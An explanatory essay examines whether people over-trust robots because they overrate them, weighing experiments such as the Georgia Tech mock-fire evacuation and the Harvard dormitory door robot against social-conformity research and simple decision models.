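# Do people over-trust robots because they overestimate what robots can do?

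## What the claim says and what it assumes

In the study of human–robot interaction, a person over-trusts a robot when they trust it more than its reliability, or the intentions behind it, warrant. Over-trust is puzzling when people follow a robot that has just failed in front of them. In a mock fire that Georgia Tech researchers staged for a 2016 paper, volunteers let a guide robot direct them away from the marked exit, although some of them had watched it go to the wrong room on the way in. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, gave the usual explanation in the university's news release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, saying that people seem to believe such machines "know more about the world than they really do".

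That may well be right, but it is an inference from what people did to what they believed. The same team offered another guess, that the robot had become an "authority figure" in the rush of an emergency. People obey authorities for several reasons, and believing them to be well informed is only one.

### Two readings of "better than they are"

The usual explanation, that people think robots are better than they are, can be read in two ways. It can mean that people rate robots above the robots' real performance, which is what Wagner's wording amounts to, or that people rate robots above themselves. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, had people play a picture-matching game with three small robots, and concluded that players who switched to the robots' answer probably did so because "they believe the robots may be better at the task than them".

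A person can easily hold one of these beliefs without the other. A shopper who thinks a calculator multiplies better than she does is right, so she isn't overestimating it. A chess master may greatly overestimate a cheap chess program and still think it plays much worse than he does.

The two claims also call for different measurements. To show that people overrate a robot, a researcher must compare their estimate of its performance with its actual record. That record isn't needed to show that people think the robot is better than they are, but the researcher must compare each person's rating of the robot with their rating of themselves. Salomons and colleagues asked their players how far they agreed that the robots were better at the game than they were, but reported no result for that question.

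With the ambiguity out of the way, the claim has three parts:

1. People believe that the robot is better at the task than they are themselves.
2. They rate the robot above its real performance.
3. That belief is what makes them follow it.

Each part of the claim can be true while the others are false. The causal part is the easiest to take for granted, because a person's high opinion of a robot seems to explain why he follows it. But he might have followed it anyway, out of politeness or because a researcher was watching. To show that the belief causes people to follow the robot, a study has to change the belief, hold the rest of the situation fixed, and see whether they still follow.

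### Trust, reliance and the beliefs behind them

The field's vocabulary makes it hard to separate over-trust from its explanation. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues argue in *Overtrusting robots* that the study of over-trust lacks conceptual clarity. Xu, a researcher at Georgia Tech, quotes a definition under which a person over-trusts a robot if they accept a risk because they believe the robot can do something it cannot. Wagner (2024), in the talk abstract *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, describes people who over-trust robots by "relying on them when they should not", which covers such people whatever they believe about the robot. A researcher who observes over-trust in Wagner's sense and then discusses it in the sense Xu quotes is assuming, without testing, that a mistaken belief caused it.

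The claim is clearer if attitudes, beliefs and behaviour are kept separate. Trust is an attitude, a readiness to depend on a robot when something would be lost if it failed. Trust requires this risk, and *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2019) builds its account of trust around it, using a definition from social psychology and representations inspired by game theory. Reliance is behaviour, acting on what the robot indicates. Over-reliance is acting on a system's advice when the advice is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right.

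Two beliefs matter for the claim, namely how good a person thinks the robot is at the task (perceived competence) and how good they think they are at it themselves (self-confidence). Self-confidence in this sense has little to do with whether someone is confident in general. Calibration is how closely people's beliefs about a system's reliability match its actual reliability, so someone who expects a robot to be right 70% of the time is well calibrated if it is right that often.

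When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far a person's estimate moves after advice. The weight on advice is the distance from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the adviser's. If someone guesses 100, hears 200 from a robot and settles on 150, the weight is 0.5. Some papers call this "influence", which can mislead because it measures only how far the estimate moved, not why.

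### Relying too much without overestimating the robot

Suppose a clerk reads damaged parcel labels next to a robot that does the same. She is right about 75% of the labels and the robot about 60%, so she does worse if she habitually adopts its answers. The table uses invented figures to show four ways she might form this habit.

| What happens | Robot's accuracy: real / what she believes | Her accuracy: real / what she believes | Thinks the robot better than herself? | Overrates the robot? | Does her belief make her follow? |
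|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She overrates the robot | 60% / 90% | 75% / 75% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She underrates herself | 60% / 60% | 75% / 50% | Yes | No | Yes |
| She gives in to pressure | 60% / 60% | 75% / 75% | No | No | No |
| She overrates the robot a little, but gives in to pressure | 60% / 70% | 75% / 75% | No | Yes | No |

If an observer counts only how often the clerk adopts the robot's answer, every row looks the same. The clerk who underrates herself judges the robot's ability correctly, so a warning about its error rate would teach her nothing. The clerk who gives in to pressure, perhaps because the supervisor who bought the robot is standing behind her, has no false belief.

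Let r be the robot's real accuracy and s the clerk's, and let r′ and s′ be what she believes these to be. Following the robot is a bad policy for her if r < s. If she follows it only because of her beliefs about accuracy, then r′ > s′. Suppose that she neither overrates the robot (r′ ≤ r) nor underrates herself (s′ ≥ s). Then r′ ≤ r < s ≤ s′, which contradicts r′ > s′. So if belief alone leads her to adopt this bad policy, she must have overrated the robot, underrated herself, or both. If she is also under pressure to follow the robot, she may have made neither mistake.

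A single instance of following bad advice is weak evidence of a mistaken belief. Suppose the clerk is right 60% of the time, a better robot is right 90% of the time, and she knows both figures. She should adopt the robot's answer every time. If their errors are independent, the robot will be wrong on about 6 labels in 100 where she would have been right. On each of those labels she over-relies by definition, even though she knows how accurate the robot is and is under no pressure. The evidence is stronger if the person already had good reason to think the robot unreliable, which is why experiments in which the robot fails first are useful.

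People can also over-trust a robot without overestimating its abilities, if they misjudge the intentions behind it. Someone who holds a door open for a delivery robot may correctly judge how well it makes deliveries but be mistaken about who sent it.

### Informational and normative influence

So far, "pressure" has meant anything that makes people follow without convincing them. Social psychologists have used more exact terms since 1955, when Deutsch and Gerard objected in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* that their colleagues lumped every kind of "group" influence together. They defined informational influence as an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative influence as an influence to conform with another's positive expectations, those that bring good feeling when met and alienation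 when not. A person may therefore follow others because their answer is evidence of what is correct, or because he wants to meet their expectations and avoid standing out, whatever he believes is correct. Conformity, changing one's answer to match that of others, can result from either kind of influence.

The usual explanation of robot-following is a claim about informational influence. Deutsch and Gerard held that this influence depends on how a person's confidence in others compares with his confidence in himself. They argued that a hard task does not by itself make other people's answers persuasive, because if everyone finds it equally hard, a person has no reason to trust their judgement above his own. They had no data on this point, but their argument favours the reading on which people compare the robot with themselves. They also expected self-doubt to make a person more open to both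 informational and normative influence, since someone unsure of his answer has less commitment to defend. An experiment that shows only that unconfident people follow robots more will therefore not distinguish between the two kinds of influence.

Deutsch and Gerard used a measuring instrument to illustrate informational influence on its own. Someone judges which of two lines is longer in an optical illusion, then learns that an instrument he has always found infallible gives the other answer. He may well change his mind, but this could hardly count as normative influence "except in the most indirect sense". It is an open question whether robots influence people in the same way. Unlike a ruler, a robot may speak and look at people, and a researcher may be watching to see whether they obey it.

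### Asch's lines

The standard illustration of normative influence is an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Asch seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and had them say aloud, in turn, which of three lines was the same length as another line. All but one of the students were Asch's accomplices, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. People who match such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but when the group was unanimously wrong, Asch's 123 participants gave its answer in 36.8% of their choices. According to Macmillan's textbook section *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, later repetitions show that conformity has declined somewhat in North America since the 1950s, but there is still a good deal of it.

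The argument for a normative reading is that people who can see the right answer do not need anyone's help to find it. Consistent with this, many of Asch's participants said they had agreed with the group while certain it was wrong, according to a later critique quoted in Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists*.

But the interviews are more mixed than the textbook version. Some who yielded had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", which is informational influence even on an easy task. Others feared that their disagreement revealed some defect in themselves, and tried to hide it. Still others gave way "not to spoil your results", so they were accommodating Asch rather than the group. Psychologists call this a demand effect, in which participants guess what the experimenter wants, or will allow to happen, and act on that guess. Any experiment in which a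 scientist hands a person over to a robot could have the same problem.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the influences by changing Asch's set-up. They tested 101 students at New York University, with 24 trials on which the others answered wrongly. Participants made 7.08 conforming errors on average when they sat face to face with three accomplices. They made 5.92 when they sat behind partitions, pressed buttons to answer, and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. Most of the conformity therefore remained when participants couldn't see the others, and much of what remained could be informational. The measure is imperfect, however, because many participants had not realised that nobody could identify their answers.

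In a third arrangement, the experimenters kept the partitions but told each set of four that they were a group competing with nineteen others for theatre tickets, which would go to the groups with the fewest errors. Conforming errors doubled to 12.47, and seven of the fifteen participants mentioned, unprompted, an obligation to the others. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the increase to normative influence, and the remarks about obligation support this explanation, though the prize may also have led participants to think that the others were trying harder and were more likely to be right.

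Writing an answer down first reduced conformity. Students who sat behind partitions and were not competing as a group made fewer than 1.5 conforming errors when they wrote down their own judgement before seeing the others'. Many experiments on advice ask for a first answer and then a final one, and giving the first answer may itself make people less likely to follow the advice.

### What Asch's participants were weighing

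Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer argued in 2006 that psychologists had emphasized conformity in Asch's experiment even though participants dissented more often than they agreed. Hodges repeats the argument in *Rethinking conformity and imitation* (2014). When the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, participants went along with it in 37% of their answers and contradicted it in the rest. About 26% of participants never conformed, 28% did so most of the time, and the typical person in between dissented nine times and agreed three times. Neither fear of ridicule nor doubt about their own eyesight explains this pattern well, since nine dissents were more than enough to earn ridicule, and doubt should have made them agree more often.

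Hodges and Geyer propose that participants were weighing truth, trust (taking seriously what others report) and social solidarity. By mostly stating what they saw and occasionally going along with the group, participants could disagree without treating the others as fools. This fits the typical nine-to-three split, but so would embarrassment that rose and fell from one trial to the next. The proposal is also slightly at odds with Asch's remark that individuals tended to be highly consistent, although he was describing people near the two extremes. Testing whether people agree more with strangers or with friends would help to decide the matter. Hodges and Geyer expect more agreement with strangers, since friends can be blunt with each other, whereas conventional theories of conformity predict the reverse.

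The caveat means that a conformity rate from Asch cannot serve as a baseline of pure social pressure for judging a robot's effect. Salomons and colleagues applied Hodges and Geyer's scheme to robots but left out solidarity, which they thought mattered more when a group has to reach a consensus. They use "truth" to mean a person's confidence in his own answer and his wish to be correct, and "trust" to mean his confidence in the other group members' abilities. Their "trust" is therefore perceived competence, and when they write that players lost trust in the robots, they mean that the players came to think less of the robots' ability at the game.

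## Experiments in which people followed faulty or suspicious robots

Researchers who write about over-trust in robots keep returning to the mock fire at Georgia Tech.

### The mock fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a main experiment with 26 people. According to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, the team recruited them at Georgia Tech, paid them $10 each and told them nothing about an emergency.

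*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, describes an experiment in which 26 volunteers each followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". It took an efficient route for 13 volunteers. For the other 13, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. The volunteers then filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article with the door closed, while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now glowing with red lights and using white arms as pointers. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

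All 26 participants followed the robot, even though, as Wagner notes, people in an emergency tend to leave the way they came in. But smoke filled the hallway they had come through, and the experiment had no comparison group without a robot, so it is unknown how many would have gone back that way on their own.

The sample was also small. None of the 13 people whom the robot had just guided badly refused to follow it, but the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 20% (the upper 95% bound). And because everyone in both groups followed the robot, comparing the groups can't show how much the bad guiding lowered people's opinion of it. A volunteer might have thought much less of the robot and still preferred its directions to her own guess.

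The team then ran 16 more people through three harsher versions. In the first, the robot stopped moving before the emergency and an experimenter told the volunteers that it had broken down. In the second, five people met what Wagner's slides call an "immobilized robot". In the third, the robot pointed six people to a dark room during the emergency, and furniture blocked the way in. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Excluding the 26 people in the main experiment leaves 11 who followed, two who waited and three who left. Even among the six directed to the dark room, most did not go back out the way they had come in.

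These follow-up groups are too small to compare with each other. Still, the researchers concluded that only errors during the emergency itself stopped people from following the robot, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* If that is right, an experimenter telling people that the robot was broken deterred them less than one absurd instruction from the robot.

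### Knowledge or authority

Wagner's explanation was based on what people think robots know. The team's other guess was that the robot had become an authority figure. Two years later, in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) stated Wagner's explanation more cautiously, writing that people "might assume a robot has knowledge".

If people follow a robot because they think it knows what to do, evidence that it doesn't should deter them. If they follow because it seems to be in charge, its record should matter less than its signs of authority, and they should stop only when its orders become absurd. The main experiment fits the authority explanation somewhat better, since the robot's bad record deterred nobody. But volunteers could also have reasoned that a robot built for emergencies would have a map of the exits, even if it was bad at finding conference rooms.

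The robot's sign makes it harder to tell whether people followed because they thought the robot knew the way out or because they saw it as an authority. When the researchers asked people why they had followed despite knowing a simpler way out, several said the sign, which had lit up during the evacuation, made the robot seem more legitimate. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) relays these answers. A fire warden's jacket similarly marks its wearer as someone who knows where the exits are and whom people are supposed to obey.

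The questionnaire answers summarised in Wagner's slides don't settle the matter either. The volunteers said that they trusted the robot. They also gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their scores for confusion changed noticeably. They had focused on the robot, and few had noticed the exit sign. Volunteers who hadn't noticed the marked exit weren't choosing the robot's directions over it. They may have followed the robot because they saw no other directions.

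The paper considers several more mundane explanations, which The Christian Science Monitor lists. The volunteers may have known that they were in no real danger. As young university students, they may have trusted technology more than most people do. They may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Only the explanation about students concerns what people believe about technology.

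The low realism scores make it a serious possibility that participants felt no danger. Trust requires risk, and a student who doesn't think the building is burning risks nothing by following a robot out of it. Participants may also have followed the robot out of politeness, which would be normative influence, or to finish the experiment, which would be a demand effect, like the wish of some of Asch's participants not to spoil his results. People balked more at the dark room than at a bad record, which fits both explanations, since going along with a robot becomes awkward only when it asks for something silly.

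"We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines," Robinette said in the institute's account. Six years later the same group wrote in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) that the effects of people's attitudes to automation, the reason for the emergency and the robot's humanlike appearance "all remain speculative". But people's tendency to follow robots appeared again in a later experiment. For *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers in Wagner's group set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% of participants followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

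### Simulated emergencies

The group had found nearly the reverse in online experiments. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner paid people to find their way out of a virtual maze under time pressure. Before each of two rounds, the players chose whether to have a robot guide them. Depending on the condition, the robot went straight to the exit, wandered before finding it, or led them to a corner with no exit and stopped.

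Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed poorly. The correlation between saying that one trusted the robot and choosing to use it was 0.745, where 1 would mean that the two always went together. As the belief explanation predicts, people thought less of the robot after it failed, and fewer of them followed it. But the correlation overstates the support for that explanation a little, because the researchers asked about trust after people had chosen, and worded the question around the choice ("I trusted the robot when I made my decision..."). People who had just decided against using the robot were unlikely to say that they trusted it.

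The robot in the real building had failed at a different job, finding a conference room rather than an exit, but that probably does not explain why the volunteers forgave it. The researchers had also built a virtual office in which events came in the same order as in the mock fire: the robot led people to a room, an emergency began, and they chose an exit. Bad guidance damaged people's trust there too, and Wagner's slides go on to discuss how to repair it. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports that in the team's earlier experiments even one mistake could cause a large loss of trust.

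Almost everything else differed between the virtual and real tests. The real building had smoke, a physical robot in the hallway and researchers nearby, and the participants were students instead of online workers. Wagner concluded that virtual tests may not capture the "visceral nature" of trusting something. This could be because fear leaves people no time to revise their opinion of the robot, or because it makes them want someone to take charge.

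Another weakness of these experiments is that participants may not recognize a staged error as an error. In pilot tests for the maze, some players followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except the right place. Others watched it run into a wall repeatedly and did not understand that it had failed. Some of the 13 volunteers whom the robot led in circles may also have thought it was looking for the door, or that such robots normally move this way.

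In the virtual office, the robot could regain people's trust by apologising, promising to be a better guide, or giving a reason such as "This exit is closer." Wagner's slides put trust at about 23% when the robot spoke soon after its mistake and about 70% when it spoke just before people chose an exit. A promise adds nothing to the robot's record, and it is hard to see why its timing should matter so much if people were estimating how good the robot is.

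People were also more likely to follow a robot instead of a crowd when the robot explained its directions. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated emergency where a crowd of animated figures went one way and the robot directed people another. The robot's reasons may convince people that it knows something the crowd doesn't, so this result fits the belief explanation better than the effect of a well-timed promise does. The volunteers in the mock fire had no crowd to follow, so their behaviour can't show whether they would have preferred the robot to other people.

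### Obeying a robot that people rate as less competent

In 2015 Salem and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire published an experiment on both what people thought of a robot and whether they obeyed it. According to *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017), it took place in a suburban house that the university had adapted for a home-care robot. People who met the robot in faulty mode rated it less competent, reliable, helpful and trustworthy than people who met it working properly. The robot then made odd requests, such as pouring orange juice over a plant, and more than half of the participants did as it asked.

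If people follow a robot only because they think it is good at the task, evidence of faults should lower its ratings and make most people stop following it. In Salem's house experiment, the faults did lower the robot's ratings, but most participants still complied with its odd requests. The requests themselves are a bigger problem for this explanation. Even a participant who thought the robot was brilliant had no reason to think it knew better than they did whether to pour juice over a plant, and could see that the juice would harm the plant.

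A defender of the belief explanation could reply that a faulty robot's rating can be lower than a working robot's and still be fairly high. The participant may also have supposed that there was a reason for the request, known to whoever programmed the robot. This second reply still explains obedience by a belief, but the belief is about the robot's purpose or its owners rather than its skill. It is also close to a demand effect, since a visitor to a researchers' house may well assume that they would not let her ruin anything that mattered. As Booth and colleagues summarise the results, people were less willing to do things that they could not undo, so they had not stopped thinking about consequences. The experiment is therefore evidence against belief in the robot's competence as the sole cause of obedience, though it could still be one of several causes.

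Faults don't always lower people's ratings of a robot. Sarkar and colleagues had people assemble a toy race car with Baxter, a two-armed factory robot. In three of the four conditions, the robot failed to pick up a part, gave wrong instructions for the first steps, or did both. These faults made no significant difference to how competent or trustworthy people judged it. The researchers suspect this is because a factory task differs from a more social one in the home. Researchers therefore need to ask people what they think of a faulty robot they have worked with, rather than assume they think less of it.

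### A robot at a locked door

Booth and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at the entrances of two Harvard dormitories in the evening, where a hidden operator made it ask passers-by, "Would you let me in?" People did not need to think the robot was clever to let it in. The doors opened only with a resident's card, signs beside them warned against letting strangers follow, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who got in that way. The 108 participants learned only afterwards that they were in an experiment, so it is hard to explain their behaviour by a wish to please the researchers.

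Only 3 of 16 people who came alone let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot asked to be let out, 4 of 10 individuals helped, but the difference from 3 of 16 could easily be chance. When the robot carried a box of cookies with the name of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 individuals and 8 of 10 groups let it in.

The cookies gave the robot an apparent purpose but did not make it look more skilful, since it was asking for help because it could not open a door. Nearly everyone who met this version said it was delivering cookies, whereas people who met the plain robot said they "couldn't determine the robot's intention". Participants also rated their trust in autonomous systems in general from 1 to 5. Those who met the plain robot outside the door averaged 3.10 and those who met the cookie robot averaged 3.06, although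 the second group was four times as likely to help. Across the whole study, people who gave higher ratings did help more often (a correlation of 0.38), but general trust in machines can't explain the effect of the cookies.

It also can't account for the groups, which averaged 3.02 with the plain robot, slightly less than people on their own. Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups felt reassured by each other's presence or suppressed private doubts. Many also laughed and talked about how "cool" the robot was. In one group, somebody asked the robot whether it had a card. The robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

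In 15 of the 72 trials, at least one participant mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 the robot was helped inside anyway. Harvard had received several bomb threats in recent years, and the researchers did not think that people were joking. Participants helped in 51% of the other trials, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), so the result does not show that suspecting a bomb makes people more helpful. The interviews may also have inflated the difference, because the researchers asked those who had helped what "concerns or hesitations" they had, which invited them to mention even a passing thought about a bomb, and asked those who had refused why they refused.

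Booth and colleagues define over-trust as the belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk. But they count every successful entry as over-trust, which assumes that everyone who let the robot in held that belief. A student who thinks the robot may be a bomb and holds the door open anyway is counted as over-trusting it, even though she does not meet the definition. The researchers suggest that such students assumed somebody else would deal with the danger, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, though no student gave this as a reason. They also suggest that refusing may have felt rude. One participant said she had helped only to get a video for Snapchat.

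Booth and colleagues did not send a human stranger to the same doors, so their experiment can't show that people trust robots in particular too readily. They cite a government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas of airports in 71 of 75 attempts.

### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

People in a dormitory or a smoky hallway have little occasion to weigh the robot's judgement against their own. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing that comparison in *Who Should I Believe?* They showed 176 people online a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a family healthcare robot in a home. The robot says that it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the medication being due at 5 p.m. Participants then said when they would take the medication if they were the user.

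They chose the robot's time in 113 cases and the remembered time in 53. One would not have taken the medication, and nine gave other answers. The researchers then asked for the likeliest reason for the disagreement, and the answers went along with the decisions:

| Likeliest reason given | People | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| Something was wrong or had changed in the robot | 35 | 16 (46%) |
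| Somebody else had altered the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that many people who suspected a malfunction or interference still followed the robot. They interpret this as a tendency to over-trust and mention mental laziness as a possible cause. The table supports the belief explanation at least as well, because people who blamed the user were nearly twice as likely to follow the robot as people who blamed the robot. Some of the 16 people who blamed the robot and still followed it may have thought its settings had been updated, since their category includes this as well as system malfunctions, and reasonably concluded that 4 p.m. was the new time. Others may have judged that an hour made no difference.

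The researchers also varied how much the robot explained. In one version it only stated the time, and in another it also described the records behind it, including a change that someone had made from a shared family account. When the robot explained, the share of people who blamed the user fell from 50% to 22%, and far more thought that somebody had altered the information. If these beliefs drove the decision, fewer people should have followed the robot when it explained. Among those who chose one of the two times, 52 of 83 followed it when it explained and 61 of 83 when it did not, but the difference was not significant, so this is weak evidence either way. The explanation also changed more than one belief. The detailed record may have made the robot's time seem better founded while making people less likely to blame the user.

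Participants' ratings of the robot did little to predict which time they chose. On a scale from 0 to 7, its performance rating averaged 4.68 among people who chose the robot's time and 4.25 among people who kept to the remembered time, again not a significant difference. Participants had no memory of their own to be more or less confident in. The story never establishes which time is correct, so choosing the robot's time was not necessarily a mistake.

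### What the researchers measured

The table lists what the researchers recorded in each study. They always recorded behaviour, and in most studies they also asked people about the robot or about machines in general. No study reported how good people thought they were at the task themselves, so none can show that people followed a robot because they thought it was better at the task than they were.

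| Study | Behaviour | Belief about the robot | Belief about oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock fire (Robinette, Li and colleagues) | Followed the robot, waited with it or left by the marked exit | Stated trust in it, after the event | Confusion, but no reported rating of their own ability to find the way out |
| Virtual maze (Robinette, Howard and Wagner) | Chose to use the robot or not, in two rounds | Trust in it, and whether it would find the exit quickly | None |
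| Home-care robot (Salem and colleagues) | Carried out odd requests or refused | Competence, reliability, helpfulness and trustworthiness | None reported |
| Dormitory door (Booth and colleagues) | Let the robot through or not | Fears about it, whether it acted autonomously, and trust in autonomous systems generally | None |
| Healthcare robot (Wang and colleagues) | Said which time they would choose, after watching a video | Competence, reliability and moral qualities, and whether it was at fault | Only whether the fictional user was at fault |

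## How belief and pressure can produce the same behaviour

A simple model of a single choice illustrates how much belief or pressure it takes to make a person follow a robot. Its numbers are invented, not fitted to data from any experiment.

Suppose an inspector and a robot check the same welds, and each calls every weld sound or faulty. The inspector is right with probability p, and she believes that the robot is right with probability r, whatever its real record. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the robot alone is right with probability r(1 − p), and she alone is right with probability p(1 − r). So when they disagree, the chance that the robot is right is

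q = r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

Suppose she is right 70% of the time, knows it, and believes the robot is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 welds, she expects the robot alone to be right on 27 and herself alone on 7, so q is 27/34, or 0.79. Given that belief, it is reasonable to follow the robot. But if the robot is actually right only 60% of the time, it alone will be right on 18 welds and she alone on 28, which makes q 0.39. Following it in all 46 disagreements lowers her score from 70 welds to 60.

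### A price for disagreeing

This inspector cares only about being right. Now suppose that openly overruling the robot also costs her something, such as an awkward moment with the manager who bought it. Let B be the value to her of being right and c the cost of disagreeing. She can expect qB if she follows the robot and (1 − q)B − c if she doesn't, so she does better by following when

q > 1/2 − c/(2B)

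If c is 0.3 times B, the threshold is 0.35. An inspector who knows that the robot is right only 60% of the time has a q of 0.39, so she follows it in public, just as the inspector who believes it is 90% accurate does. In private, c is zero and the threshold returns to 0.5, so she ignores the robot.

Pressure of this size lowers the accuracy she requires of the robot from 70% to about 56%, so her belief about the robot still matters. She would follow a robot she knew to be wrong only if c were larger than B, which need not take much pressure if little depends on being right. Asch's participants had little to gain from naming the correct line, so mild embarrassment could have outweighed that gain.

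The size of c depends on the setting. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) lists publicness, evaluation and relationships among the sources of normative pressure, and notes that people have more to lose by deviating when they will meet again. An inspector who works beside the same manager every day would therefore have a larger c than a visitor to a laboratory.

An audience can also make people follow an AI's recommendations less often. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 online workers to categorise images with recommendations from an AI system. Workers switched to the AI's answer in about 30.5% of cases when an evaluator could see only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could also see how often they switched. Their accuracy was also lower in the second condition, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Almog assigned workers to the conditions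 at random, so different opinions of the AI are unlikely to explain these results. The workers feared that relying heavily on the AI would make them seem unsure of their own judgement. In the model, this fear counts against following and raises the threshold above 0.5.

Models of opinion in groups allow for both conformity and its opposite. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) describes a model by Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner that separates people's true beliefs from the opinions they state. When the model's measure of the wish to conform is negative, people state opinions that set them apart from their group.

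### Self-doubt that looks like faith in the robot

The formula for q is easier to interpret as odds:

q/(1 − q) = [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − p)/p]

When the robot and the inspector disagree, the odds that the robot is right are its overall odds of being right divided by hers. Halving her odds has the same effect as doubling the robot's. Suppose she comes to think she does no better than a coin toss, while still believing, correctly, that the robot is 60% accurate. Then q is 0.6 and she follows the robot, even in private. She would be just as ready to follow it if she rated herself at 70% and the robot at 78%.

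Self-doubt has a limited effect in a two-option task. Someone who thought she did worse than chance could give the opposite answer, so her estimate of her own accuracy (p) should not fall below 0.5. If her errors and the robot's are independent, the probability she gives to the robot being right when they disagree (q) then cannot exceed her estimate of the robot's accuracy (r). For example, if she thinks the robot is 80% likely to be right when they disagree, she must also believe that it is at least 80% accurate overall.

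Lee and Moray argued in 1994 that people's use of automation depends on how far they trust it relative to their confidence in doing the job by hand. The idea grew out of experiments in Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), in which operators of a simulated pasteurization plant could choose between automatic and manual control. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers. This is good evidence that self-confidence matters, but not all of the fit comes from comparing it with trust, because the model also included operators' earlier use of automatic control and the individual biases, which corresponded to their general attitudes to automation.

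Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, formalised the comparison. In their model, operators' beliefs about the automation's capability and their own gradually change their trust and self-confidence. Their preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence. They switch to manual control only when self-confidence exceeds trust by a set margin, and switch back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin. In an experiment where 24 people ran a simulated juice plant, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance, although Gao and Lee had chosen its settings partly by searching for a good fit.

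Inertia can also keep people following a robot. Someone who already relies on a machine may continue until her confidence in herself exceeds her confidence in it by some margin, even if nobody is watching. The volunteers in the mock fire had already followed the robot once, to the conference room, so some of them may have kept following it out of inertia.

People may be better or worse at a task than they think. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), 155 undergraduates dispatched trucks as they filled up, while also matching package codes. They could turn on an alert that told them when a truck was ready. When the codes were harder to match, they dispatched 57% of trucks on time instead of 63%, but their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand hardly changed (6.33 out of 10 instead of 6.55, not a significant difference). To predict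 whether such people will follow a machine, the model should use the p they believe rather than the p a researcher measures.

The students who never turned the alert on had much more confidence in themselves than trust in the alert, and the gap was smaller among those who used it. But Patton asked for these ratings after the students had chosen, and the choice itself may have changed the ratings. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found such an effect when people planned events with help from a text-generating AI system. In their second study, they chose at random who would receive advice, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

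Patton also reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of only 0.13 between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. Under the model, we might expect a weak correlation because trust is at best a rough measure of r, and behaviour also depends on p and c. Poor measurement could also weaken the correlation.

Self-confidence measured one question at a time predicts people's choices better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants adopted an AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their first answer, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, but it remained when they controlled for whether the person and the AI were right.

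### Moving part of the way

When the answer is a number, a person can compromise. Suppose the inspector and the robot each estimate the length of a crack, with independent errors that are not biased towards long or short. The weight on the robot's estimate that makes her final error smallest, on average, is

w = (her error variance) / (her error variance + the robot's error variance)

Variance is the average squared error. If her typical error is 4 mm and she believes the robot's is 2 mm, the variances are 16 and 4, and the best weight on the robot's estimate is 16/20, or 0.8. If the robot's typical error is really 8 mm, the best weight is 16/80, or 0.2. She should still move a little towards a robot that is much worse than she is, because their errors partly cancel, but moving too far makes her less accurate than she would be alone. A weight of 0.2 reduces her typical error from 4 mm to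 about 3.6 mm, while a weight of 0.5 raises it to about 4.5 mm.

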